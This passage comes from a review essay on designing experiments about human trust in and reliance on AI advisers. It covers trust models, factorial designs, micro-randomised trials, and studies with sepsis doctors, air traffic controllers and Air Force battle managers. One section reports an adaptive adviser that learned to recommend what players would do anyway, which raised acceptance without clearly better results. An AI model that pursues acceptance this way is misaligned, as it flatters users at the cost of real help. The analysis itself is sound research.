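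When the maps conflicted, the informed group reported less mental demand and effort. The uninformed group in that condition also rated the food adviser as causing trouble more often, although the advisers were equally accurate. That last difference could easily be chance, because it was one of 28 comparisons (two advisers, seven scales and two conditions).

Narayanan and Feigh do not report testing what participants believed about the advisers after reading the explanation, so some people may have misunderstood or ignored it. The tasks were independent, with new maps each time, and participants got feedback after every task and had no deadline. With a deadline, the informed group's speed might have been an advantage. If the decisions had been linked, the group's extra mistakes might have done more harm.

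### Trust after every recommendation

Trust can rise and fall many times during a longer task. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) measured trust after every decision in a simulated search for gunmen in a town. At each of 40 sites, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and an AI adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending the vehicle takes about 15 seconds, but a player who goes in without it loses five points of health if there is a threat.

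Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that players had 25 minutes and that 23 of the sites contained threats. Players could not recover health or time lost at a site during the mission, but their decision at one site did not change what they would find at the next.

After each site, players reported their trust on a slider from 0 to 100. The adviser also kept its own estimate of their trust, based on two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Expected trust is

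α / (α + β).

A successful recommendation adds an amount *v*ˢ to α, and a failed one adds *v*ᶠ to β. Both amounts differ from person to person. Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. If α is 3 and β is 2, trust is 0.6, and a success would raise it to 4/6, or 0.67, while a failure would lower it to 3/7, or 0.43. Later in the mission, with α at 30 and β at 20, the same events would move trust only to 0.61 or 0.58. In this model, trust therefore becomes steadier with experience.

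A recommendation counts as a success if it turned out at least as well for the player as the alternative would have, given how much the player values health compared with time. Suppose there is a threat, and injury and delay each lose the player 10 points before weighting. A player who weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3 loses 3 points for the delay if they send the vehicle and 7 for the injury if they go in without it, so advice to send it succeeds. The same advice fails for a player with the opposite weights.

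This rule judges advice by its outcome. If the chance of a threat is 70%, advice to send the vehicle will count as a failure 30% of the time, even if the player is cautious. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, trust was often low even when the adviser and the person were equally cautious, because many precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

The model also predicts what players will do. A player with trust *t* accepts a recommendation with probability

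*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*,

where *q* is the probability that the player would choose that action without trusting the adviser. This has the same form as the formula Tejeda and colleagues used for concurrent advice. The adviser uses it in reverse to learn what the player values. If a player keeps sending the vehicle against advice, the adviser's estimate of how much that player values health goes up.

### Does it help to share the player's priorities?

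Bhat and Shi compared three versions of this adviser. One assumed that the player shared its priorities. Another learned the player's priorities but still based its recommendations on its own, and a third adopted the priorities it learned. Every participant completed one mission with each version, in a balanced order. In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from a good estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it started with no information about what people prefer.

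| | No learning | Learns but doesn't adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Experiment 1: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 2: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Experiment 2: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

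Adapting made little difference in the first experiment, except that players said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that didn't learn (p = .012). In the second, players trusted the adaptive adviser much more, followed it more often and reported a lower workload. Team performance, which combines remaining health and time according to each player's stated priorities, did not differ significantly in either experiment.

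Players followed more of the adaptive adviser's recommendations in the second experiment, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had more influence. Bhat and colleagues suggest that players had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same with all three versions of the adviser. The adaptive adviser learned to recommend what players were going to do anyway. Judged only by acceptance and trust, it would have seemed a better adviser, although the team's results were not clearly better.

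The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports identical figures for 24 people, so it seems to describe the second experiment again rather than a replication. Its simulations suggest that different priorities reduce trust mainly when threats are common. But the simulated people followed the trust model, so this result depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment couldn't test whether different priorities matter less when threats are rare, because the 24 students faced only one level of threat.

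### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

The trust model starts each mission with some level of trust, which may depend on what the person did before. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, people chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

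People whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. General optimism about AI could explain some of this, because an optimist will give high estimates in every task. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left earlier estimates out of the analysis. This is better evidence that experience carried over, because the order of tasks was random.

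Biswas and colleagues treat starting fresh with each task as the rational response. That standard seems too strict when the same assistant does every task, because someone who has seen an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans.

They also measured how fast people changed their minds. Before each task, they asked what people would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says that a right answer would raise this to 64% and a wrong one would lower it to 54%. Those answers imply that the starting belief carries as much weight as nine earlier observations:

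(9 × 0.60 + 1) / 10 = 0.64 and (9 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.54.

The researchers used each person's earlier answers to calculate how far each new result should move that person's belief. People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far (slope 0.52, standard error 0.06). In the example, a right answer would raise the estimate to about 62% instead of 64%.

Part of this gap may come from measurement error. Noisy answers to the "what if" questions would make the calculated steps noisy too, which would push the slope towards zero. The questions seem to have been hard to answer, since the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials, but looser rules gave similar slopes.

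People's beliefs about the AI were also associated with how they used it. In a statistical model that included both these beliefs and self-confidence, the odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when a person's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was ten points higher. A questionnaire about the AI alone misses the influence of self-confidence.

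The carrier game used advisers of differing quality, so a player's opening decisions may have reflected the advisers in the previous game. Asking players to estimate the advisers' quality before each game would show how much belief carried over. Varying the order of good and bad advisers would help avoid mistaking this carryover for an effect of the game itself.

### When asking changes the answer

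Asking people questions about an adviser can change what they think of it. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 people 21 images with labels from a simulated AI system. One group said whether they agreed with each label, and the other only acknowledged seeing it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate the decision to AI in future. The group that had judged the labels gave consistently higher ratings.

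Humr and Canan counted ratings of at least 75 as decisions to delegate and compared the groups using the law of total probability. Suppose that 60% of the people asked agree with a label and half of those would delegate, while 10% of those who disagree would delegate. The overall share is then

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34%.

If the question had no effect, about 34% of the people who were never asked it should also delegate. The data broke this rule at most of the time intervals Humr and Canan tested. They model the gap with mathematics from quantum theory, but the simpler conclusion is that a question about one label affected a later answer about trust.

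The ratings measured what people said they would do, and nobody delegated anything. Participants had to wait a minimum of 5 to 35 seconds before rating, so the experiment doesn't show how questions affect people in a hurry. The AI was right only 48% of the time, and participants believed the labels came from several systems, so the effect might differ with one adviser they could get to know.

Researchers who ask participants about their beliefs during play should also include a randomly chosen group that answers no questions until the end. Comparing the two groups would show whether the questions changed how people played or how they answered the final questionnaire.

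### Asking while the clock runs

Bhat and Shi stopped the mission clock whenever the trust slider appeared, so answering didn't use up mission time. The pause also gave players a chance to plan their next move. Hiding the game during the question would make planning harder, though players could still think ahead.

If the clock can't stop, asking between decisions interrupts players least. In the carrier game, they have about half a minute between decisions and would otherwise spend it watching the battle, so even a five-second question takes time away from that. As with first answers, asking at only one randomly chosen decision per game limits the interruption. Forty players with six games each would give about 34 answers for each of the seven decisions, enough to show roughly how average trust changes during a game, but not how each player's trust changes.

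Longer questions can wait until play ends, but the researcher should ask them before showing the final score. A player who has just learned they lost may think worse of everything, including an adviser that did well. Asking for the trust ratings again after the score appears would show how much the result changed them.

If researchers can't ask the player questions, they can estimate trust from the player's choices, using a model like the one Bhat and Shi used. But such a model assumes that people with more trust accept more advice, so its estimates can't be used to test whether they do.

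## Separating the effects of linkage, delay and the clock

If people rely on an AI adviser more in the carrier game than in a one-step task, the cause could be the linked decisions, the delayed result or the clock. To find out which, an experimenter needs to compare versions of one game that differ in one feature at a time.

### Eight versions of one game

Suppose people play a simplified carrier game with one adviser, and the battle pauses while the player decides. Each person plays six games of seven decisions. In the *linked* versions, damage and used aircraft carry over to the next decision, while in the *reset* versions the software loads an unrelated position after every decision. Players see a score either after each decision or only as a total at the end of the game, and the deadline for each decision is either tight or loose.

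Combining these settings gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, an arrangement called a *factorial design*. The experimenter randomly assigns each person to one version. This table gives invented results for overreliance, here the share of harmful recommendations that people followed:

| | Loose deadline | Tight deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, score at once | 30% | 36% |
| Reset, score at the end | 34% | 40% |
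| Linked, score at once | 32% | 38% |
| Linked, score at the end | 42% | 60% |

An experimenter who ran only the top-left and bottom-right versions would find a difference of 30 percentage points but could not explain it. With all eight, the experimenter can break the difference down. Separately, linking the decisions adds 2 points, delaying the score adds 4 and tightening the deadline adds 6, for a total of 12. Linkage and delay together add 6 points beyond their separate effects, since 30 + 2 + 4 is 36 and the table has 42. The remaining 12 points appear only when all three features are present.

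When the score is immediate and the deadline is loose, comparing the linked and reset versions shows whether people use advice differently if the consequences carry over to later decisions. Comparing tight with loose deadlines shows how much reliance depends on having time to check. Delaying the score makes credit assignment harder in every version. If linkage makes it even harder, as Parakh and Feigh suggest, delay should raise overreliance more in the linked versions. In the table, delay adds 10 or 22 points in the linked versions and 4 in the reset versions.

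Such combined effects are hard to measure. Suppose 320 people take part, 40 per version, and their overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect of linkage compares 160 people with 160 others and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error is 4.5 points for how much linkage changes the effect of delay, and 8.9 points for the effect that needs all three features. An observed three-way effect of 12 points could easily be due to chance. Measuring it as precisely as the average effect of linkage would take 16 times as many people.

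### Versions that are awkward to build

In the reset versions, the experimenter can give each player the 42 positions that one linked player faced, with the same advice, in shuffled order. If the reset positions were all openings, only linked players would face difficult late-game positions.

Comparing linked and reset versions also requires a fair score. If the score covers only the next minute of battle, holding aircraft back looks like a mistake, and the same advice could be right in a linked version but wrong in a reset one. The software can avoid this by scoring each decision by the value it lost over the rest of the game.

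That score also lets experimenters give linked players immediate feedback, even though the real result is still several decisions away. But an estimate of the points lost is better feedback than most real tasks provide, and it may teach people to play well.

Linked players with a delayed score still learn some results early, because they can see in the next position how badly the enemy has damaged their carrier. They need that information, so hiding it would be a problem. A reasonable compromise is to show everyone, including reset players, the minute of battle that follows each decision, and to delay only the score.

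Each decision needs its own deadline, because a total time budget would link the decisions in the reset versions. Even then, a ten-second deadline puts more pressure on a player reading a new position than on one who watched it develop. Showing each position for a few seconds before the advice appears and the clock starts would reduce this difference. Asking players afterwards how hurried they felt would show whether any difference remained.

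### If only two features are affordable

Dropping the clock as a factor leaves four versions to build and pilot instead of eight. The experiment still needs the same number of people, because every participant in a factorial design contributes to the estimate of every average effect. With 320 people, the standard error of the average linkage effect is 2.2 points with either four or eight versions.

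Linkage and the timing of the score are the better pair to keep, since one-step experiments have tested time limits many times but have rarely tested feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case, and none randomly varied whether people received this feedback.

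Across those studies, teams with feedback did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (0.12 standard deviations), and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Among studies that also explained the AI's advice, the gap was wider (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). As Berger and colleagues say, only experiments that vary feedback directly can show that it causes the difference.

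Some experiments outside that set have varied feedback. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) crossed feedback after each question with three roles for the AI: adviser, peer and decision-maker under human supervision. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) suggested that the effect of feedback on trust and performance changed over time, which is a reason to report results game by game.

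The experimenter still has to choose a deadline, and the choice can change the result. In the invented table, the combined effect of linkage and delay exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 6 points with a loose deadline and by 18 with a tight one. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* warns that time limits can interact with anything else that changes between conditions. An experimenter who wants to explain behaviour in a hurried task should use the tight deadline in every condition and draw conclusions only about hurried players.

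### People alone and the AI alone

Two further groups of games show what the advice contributes. In one, people play without an adviser. In the other, the AI's recommendations take effect with no person involved.

If people alone average 50 points, the AI alone 60 and the team 58, the advice helped people, but the team would have scored higher by accepting all of it. Without the AI-alone games, the experimenter would see only the 8-point gain. These games require only computer time, and two sets are enough, one linked and one reset, because neither the deadline nor the timing of the score affects the AI's moves.

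Each of the eight versions needs its own group playing without advice, because people's unaided play may differ between versions. Harder versions produce more mistakes of every kind, and without these groups the extra mistakes can look like overreliance. Suppose people without advice choose the harmful action 20% of the time in the reset version and 30% in the linked one, and people with advice choose it 34% and 44% of the time. If the experimenter looks only at people with advice, overreliance seems to rise by 10 points, but the advice adds 14 points in both versions. If eight extra groups are too many, the experimenter should add them first to the versions whose comparison matters most.

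An experiment can also combine a no-advice group with a planned AI failure. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos in three rounds. One group had no AI, another had a helpful assistant, and a third had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the last. This design measures both the benefit of good help and the harm from bad help that follows it.

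### Diverging histories

Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start of a game, because players who choose differently then face different states and receive different advice. For example, one courier might sort the van, then be advised to "use the new route" and accept. Another might not sort it, then be advised to "keep delivering" and refuse. Their different responses could be due to the person, the state of the game or the advice.

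Comparing only players who reach the same state doesn't solve this, because their earlier choices brought them there. Suppose half of all players accept 90% of advice and the other half accept 30%, whatever the state. Accepting the first recommendation leads to state A and rejecting it leads to state B. Three-quarters of the players in state A are then from the 90% group, so 75% of players there accept the next recommendation, compared with 37.5% in state B. State A appears to increase reliance, although it has no effect on it.

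The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same starting states and compare only first decisions and final results. Both comparisons are fair, but the experimenter learns little about what happened in between. The starting states should cover a range of difficulty. To train and test their wildfire AI, Straitouri and colleagues sorted starting states into five levels by how well the best simple strategy did from each, and the same method would work for choosing players' starting states.

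To study later decisions, the experimenter can save positions from the middle of real games and have many people play on from each one. If a position is saved just before the fourth decision, for example, everyone who starts there faces that decision with the same advice. However, they did not create the situation, and they have no experience of the adviser in that game. A player who has just lost two aircraft by following advice may treat the next recommendation differently from a newcomer who sees only that two aircraft are missing.

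Replaying a recorded episode with fixed advice gives every player the same history. At each step, players state what they would do, and the recording then continues with the original move. This suits questions about trust and blame because everyone sees the same mistakes in the same order. However, players' choices no longer affect later steps, so the task is no longer cascaded for them.

The remaining remedy keeps the game intact and randomly varies the advice at chosen steps. At the fourth decision, for example, the software might recommend the best action to a random half of players and a slightly worse one to the rest. The two halves have the same mix of histories, so any difference in what they do next comes from the advice. If the software varies only one step per game, the difference between the two halves' final scores also measures the effect of the advice at that step.

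Health researchers use a similar method, the *micro-randomised trial*, which randomly assigns a treatment at each decision point. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), software gave psychotherapy students one of four review activities after each practice session, each equally likely regardless of what had come before. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs, recommends micro-randomised trials for questions about short-term effects.

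### What random variation does to reliance

Varying advice at random makes the adviser less consistent, and people may respond to the inconsistency. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models people who pay less attention to advice when they see it on fewer cases, or when they have seen it fail more often. Mixing conditions can also weaken an effect. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automated cues made people more efficient at difficult judgments when they saw one type of cue at a time, but the gain was less apparent when the types came in random order.

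Evidence from a real court is less worrying. A judge in Wisconsin saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) examined 1,891 of the judge's decisions on 274 dates and found no significant evidence that scores on earlier cases affected later decisions. The study covered only one judge, though, and the researchers acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

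Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate how large the error could be. Suppose people become more inclined to agree with an adviser the more they see of it. In a long experiment that shows advice on a random share *p* of decisions, the estimated benefit of always having advice is wrong by

−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*,

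where *μ* is the adviser's accuracy and *β* is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing. With *p* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2, the experiment underestimates the benefit by 6 percentage points. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes with exposure.

Their alternative is to randomise people instead of decisions. Some always have advice, some never do, some start partway through and others stop partway through. This invented example gives average scores in game six:

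| Advice received | Score in game six |
|---|---|
| Never | 60 |
| In game six only | 66 |
| In all six games | 70 |
| In games one to five only | 57 |

Advice raises newcomers' scores by 6 points, and getting used to it adds 4 more. People who lose it after five games score 3 points lower than people who never had it, which suggests that their own play has got worse. In a cascaded task, people should start or stop receiving advice between games, so that everyone begins game six from the same position. If the change came mid-game, the groups would already be in different positions, and the effects of habit and position would be mixed.

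This design gives less precise estimates because each group is small. In simulations of growing agreement with the adviser, it needed at least about 175 people to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than randomising each decision did when *β* was 0.2, and about 3,700 when *β* was 0.05. A laboratory with 40 volunteers would do better to vary the advice at one step per game.

### Why 130 observations may be worth 59

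Whatever the design, repeated decisions by one person are not independent evidence, and a player's fifth game tells the researcher less than a first game by someone new. If *n* people each provide *m* observations, and any two observations from the same person have correlation *ρ*, the data are worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. The carrier study's 26 players provide five game-to-game changes each, or 130 in all. If *ρ* is 0.3, they are worth 130/2.2, or about 59.

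Adding people helps more than adding games. With 20 changes each, the same 26 players would provide 520 observations, equivalent to about 78 independent ones. Recruiting 104 people for five changes each would also give 520 observations, but these would be equivalent to about 236 independent ones.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot can provide a better estimate. The formula applies mainly to comparisons between people, such as linked against reset players. Comparing each person's games after losses with their own games after wins removes the effect of steady habits and can be more precise. Consecutive changes are harder to analyse because they share a game. A player who was unusually cautious in game three will seem to become more cautious between games two and three, and less cautious between games three and four.

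A *mixed-effects model* handles repeated decisions by including a term for each person:

log-odds of following advice = *β*₀ + *β*₁*L* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃*C* + combinations + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ.

*L*, *D* and *C* are 1 for linked decisions, a delayed score and a tight deadline, respectively, and 0 otherwise. *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s general tendency to follow advice, and *v*ⱼ is the general tendency of people to follow it in position *j*. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) used a model of this kind, with terms for participants and for the items they judged. Without *u*ᵢ, 42 decisions by one trusting player would count as 42 separate pieces of evidence that the version they played encourages trust. A simple check is to average each person's decisions and compare the averages.

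### Do long series of trials cause overreliance?

The number of decisions could itself affect reliance, because bored or tired people may stop checking advice. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose the occupation of each biography's subject from five options. An AI system suggested answers, 80% of which were correct. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent to their phones. Half the conditions included explanations of the AI's suggestions.

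Every block of five biographies contained one wrong suggestion, so the researchers could track overreliance through the series. It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the tenth (p = .001), and people also spent less time on each biography. The blocks came in random order, so harder items at the end can't explain the rise. But overreliance also rose in the short sessions when people saw explanations, and fell slightly when they didn't.

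Zhang and colleagues compared one session with ten short ones, and the result depended on the unit of analysis. People in the short sessions overrelied significantly more when the analysis used the averages for each block (p < .001), but not when it used one average per person (p = .208). The 40 block averages all came from the same 47 people, so a few trusting participants in one group could raise all ten of its averages. The comparison by person is more believable, and it doesn't settle whether short sessions increase overreliance. The short sessions also may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

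Later summaries claim more than these data support. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, suggests that people may become more likely to overrely on such a system as they become familiar with it, regardless of how the sessions are arranged. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) states that overreliance grew even with short, spread-out interactions, but does not mention the condition in which overreliance fell.

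Other studies have found different trends. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found no change in reliance over its series of tasks, which it attributes to a lack of feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe no feedback either, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. In three datasets with results for each trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants increasingly relied on the AI to confirm whether news was false and did not learn to detect false news themselves.

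None of these later studies compares one long session with several short ones. Long series of decisions remain common, such as the 50 predictions in *More Isn't Always Better*. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most experiments still use a single session. A factorial experiment should therefore give every group the same number of decisions and spread harmful advice throughout the session so that any trend is visible.

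### Choices to fix in advance

Researchers can analyze cascaded tasks in many ways, and each additional analysis is another chance to find a significant result by luck. Two definitions of a bad game, two ways to code strategies and two exclusion rules give eight possible analyses. If the eight were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 34%. Because they share data, the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

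In the carrier study, the shift towards caution after losses was significant only under some definitions of a loss. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by analysing the score itself. If they need one, they should set it from pilot games. Strategy codes need written rules for borderline cases, such as how many aircraft make a game "mostly attack". Software or people who don't know the result should apply these rules.

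Exclusions are safest when the reason is unrelated to how people played. Parakh and Feigh left out three people whose six games had all used the same scenario, and one who had used the interface incorrectly. Excluding people for missing deadlines is riskier. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, 22% of the 751 people under time pressure missed at least one deadline. The comparison group had a minimum waiting time instead of a deadline, so nobody in it could miss one. *Prosocial behavior and gender* describes an earlier online experiment whose main analysis kept only people who had obeyed the time limits.

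Suppose the 22% who miss deadlines are careful people who follow 30% of harmful advice, everyone else follows 50%, and the deadline doesn't change how much anyone follows. The hurried and unhurried groups then both average 45.6%. Excluding people who missed a deadline raises the hurried group's average to 50% and creates a false effect of 4.4 points. To prevent this, researchers should analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, and decide before the first game how to count a missed deadline.

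## Testing with professionals and in realistic exercises

Most players in the game studies learned the task in the same session in which researchers measured how they used advice. Doctors, air traffic controllers and military planners have years of practice, and they know the harm a mistake could do in a real case, even when they are working on a simulated one. Some experiments with professionals have found familiar patterns of reliance, but few combine linked decisions, time pressure and published measurements.

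### Doctors treating sepsis

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a cascaded task. Doctors repeatedly decide whether to give or remove fluid and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each choice affects the patient's condition at the next decision.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested how AI advice affects sepsis treatment decisions. They recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States, 92% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each doctor read at least four of six difficult cases based on real patients and, for each, chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. The case then ended, so doctors did not make a series of decisions about the same patient. The researchers report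 no time limit, and doctors took a median of 106 seconds per decision.

Five sepsis specialists rated every plan in advance. A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that case had a higher rating. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of three kinds of advice and showed it on all but one of the doctor's cases.

| Advice | What the doctor saw | Optimal choices | Optimal if doctors always followed the advice |
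|---|---|---|---|
| None | The case only | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment | The plan with the lowest estimated risk of death | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | Two or three plans with low estimated risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | One to three plans with the highest estimated risk | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did significantly better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid (p = .002). In the preregistered analysis, which used the specialists' full seven-point ratings, that difference was only just significant (p = .049). None of the three kinds of advice produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice, although the recommended treatment came close (p = .077).

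Doctors who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it, but most of that gap reflects their own skill. Doctors without advice were already 15 percentage points above the result of always following the recommendation, and seeing it added at most nine more.

A shortlist of options had helped players in the wildfire game but did not help these doctors. The wildfire AI played better than people, whereas the sepsis AI did worse than the doctors on these cases. The wildfire players also had to choose from the AI's shortlist, while the doctors could choose any plan.

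### Moving part of the way towards advice

To find out how recommendations changed doctors' choices, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the plans on a grid, with fluid treatment on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a plan *adjacent* if it was one step from the recommended plan. Doctors chose the recommended plan itself 8.0% of the time without advice and 26.8% of the time with it (p < .001). Adjacent plans were no more common overall (33.3% without advice, 33.2% with it), but that average combines two opposite changes:

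| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent plans without advice | Adjacent plans with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The rise with poor advice was not significant by itself (p = .09), but the two changes differed significantly (p < .001). The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. The published averages imply that only two of the six cases had good recommendations, so peculiarities of those two could affect the results considerably.

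Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that doctors selectively adapted weak advice into better plans. But the same pattern could appear if doctors moved one step towards every recommendation, whatever its quality. About half of unaided choices were adjacent to the good recommendations, so one step would take those doctors to the recommended plan. Most doctors started further from the poor recommendations, and one step would often leave them at an adjacent plan. Asking doctors for an answer before showing them the recommendation would show where each one started.

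When the recommendation was poor, plans adjacent to it were far more likely to be optimal than distant ones, so moving part of the way toward it often helped. In one case, the share of doctors who chose to start a vasopressor only under a stated condition, such as a poor response to fluid, was 24 percentage points higher. The AI could not recommend conditional plans, so a measure that counted only exact matches would have missed this possible influence of the advice.

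### Estimating the effect of a whole course of treatment

The researchers also used hospital records to estimate how well the AI's recommendations would work over a whole series of decisions. They compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients, giving more weight to records in which the two agreed. They scored survival as 15 points and death as −15, with smaller adjustments for changes in the severity of illness.

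By this estimate, following the AI would have scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' own decisions (p = .003). Among patients for whom plausible treatments differed widely, following it would have scored 1.43 points lower. That deficit could easily be due to chance, but the AI's advantage was significantly smaller for these patients than for the rest (p = .026). An adviser can therefore be better than doctors on average and still be weak in the cases where doctors most want help.

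Such estimates become less reliable over many linked decisions. The AI agreed with doctors on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions. If these agreements were independent, the AI and the doctor would agree on both treatments about 61% of the time, but they would do so ten times in a row for fewer than 1% of patients. Estimates for long treatments may therefore depend heavily on a few records.

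### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

Air traffic control is closer to the timed games because the aircraft keep moving while the controller decides. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, the controller might turn one of them, which also changes its position relative to all the other traffic.

A European project called MUFASA studied whether air traffic controllers prefer software whose advice matches their own way of solving conflicts between aircraft. Some of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, presented as the software's. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report that matching advice improved acceptance and performance. Yet controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

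To find out why, Westin and colleagues ran real-time simulations with 14 controllers. They examined three possible causes: controllers might solve the same problem differently at different times, they might judge a solution differently if they think it came from software, or the way the display presents a solution might affect whether they accept it.

How to interpret acceptance rates depends on why controllers reject their own past solutions. Suppose they reject 24% of those solutions and 35% of solutions in a different style. If the 24% comes from ordinary inconsistency, only the other 11 percentage points could be due to the mismatch in style. If it comes from distrust of software, many of the rejections would continue even if the style changed. Telling a random half of controllers that a replay came from a colleague would help separate these explanations.

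A smaller experiment also gives less certain evidence that matching advice helps. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, nine trainee controllers directed traffic in short real-time scenarios. They accepted advice more often when it matched, and the difference was about as large as in earlier studies but not statistically significant. With only nine people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

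Even if controllers clearly accepted matching advice more often, that would not show that it leads to better decisions. A perfect replay of a controller's own solution can save time, but it can't improve on that solution. The adaptive adviser in the search for gunmen had a similar limitation.

A later project, MAHALO, studied both matching advice and advice that comes with an explanation. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes trials with 35 working controllers in two EU countries. CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were open to using the system but less willing to act on its solutions without inspecting them first. Inspection takes time, so an experiment with light traffic may reveal little about what controllers would do when they are busy.

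### The US Air Force's DASH exercises

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) resemble the carrier game on a much larger scale. In each two-week exercise, software teams build AI tools for battle managers, who coordinate aircraft and other forces. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat under time pressure.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first exercise, held in April 2025. Battle managers worked out what actions they could take against a target, first without AI and then in similar scenarios with it. An officer leading the programme said that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software made about as many errors as people. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice could account for some of the gain.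 Starting half the crews with the AI tools would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

The published results of the second exercise, in July 2025, are hard to reconcile. The task was to choose the best weapon for a target. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general says the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was 120 times as fast and produced about three times as many options. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the programme's director says it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many. The two officers may have been describing different tools or measures, but neither account explains the difference.

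They also emphasize different things about quality. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as about as accurate as people. The general warned that the software's plans were not always viable. For example, it had chosen an infrared weapon for use in cloudy weather. Both statements could be true if people also made many mistakes.

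Producing more options doesn't necessarily speed up the whole decision. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes per problem. The tools ranked their solutions, which could save most of that time, but only if the ranking was reliable. An experiment should therefore measure the time until a person commits to a plan as well as the time the software takes to suggest one.

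### A best tool compared with typical people

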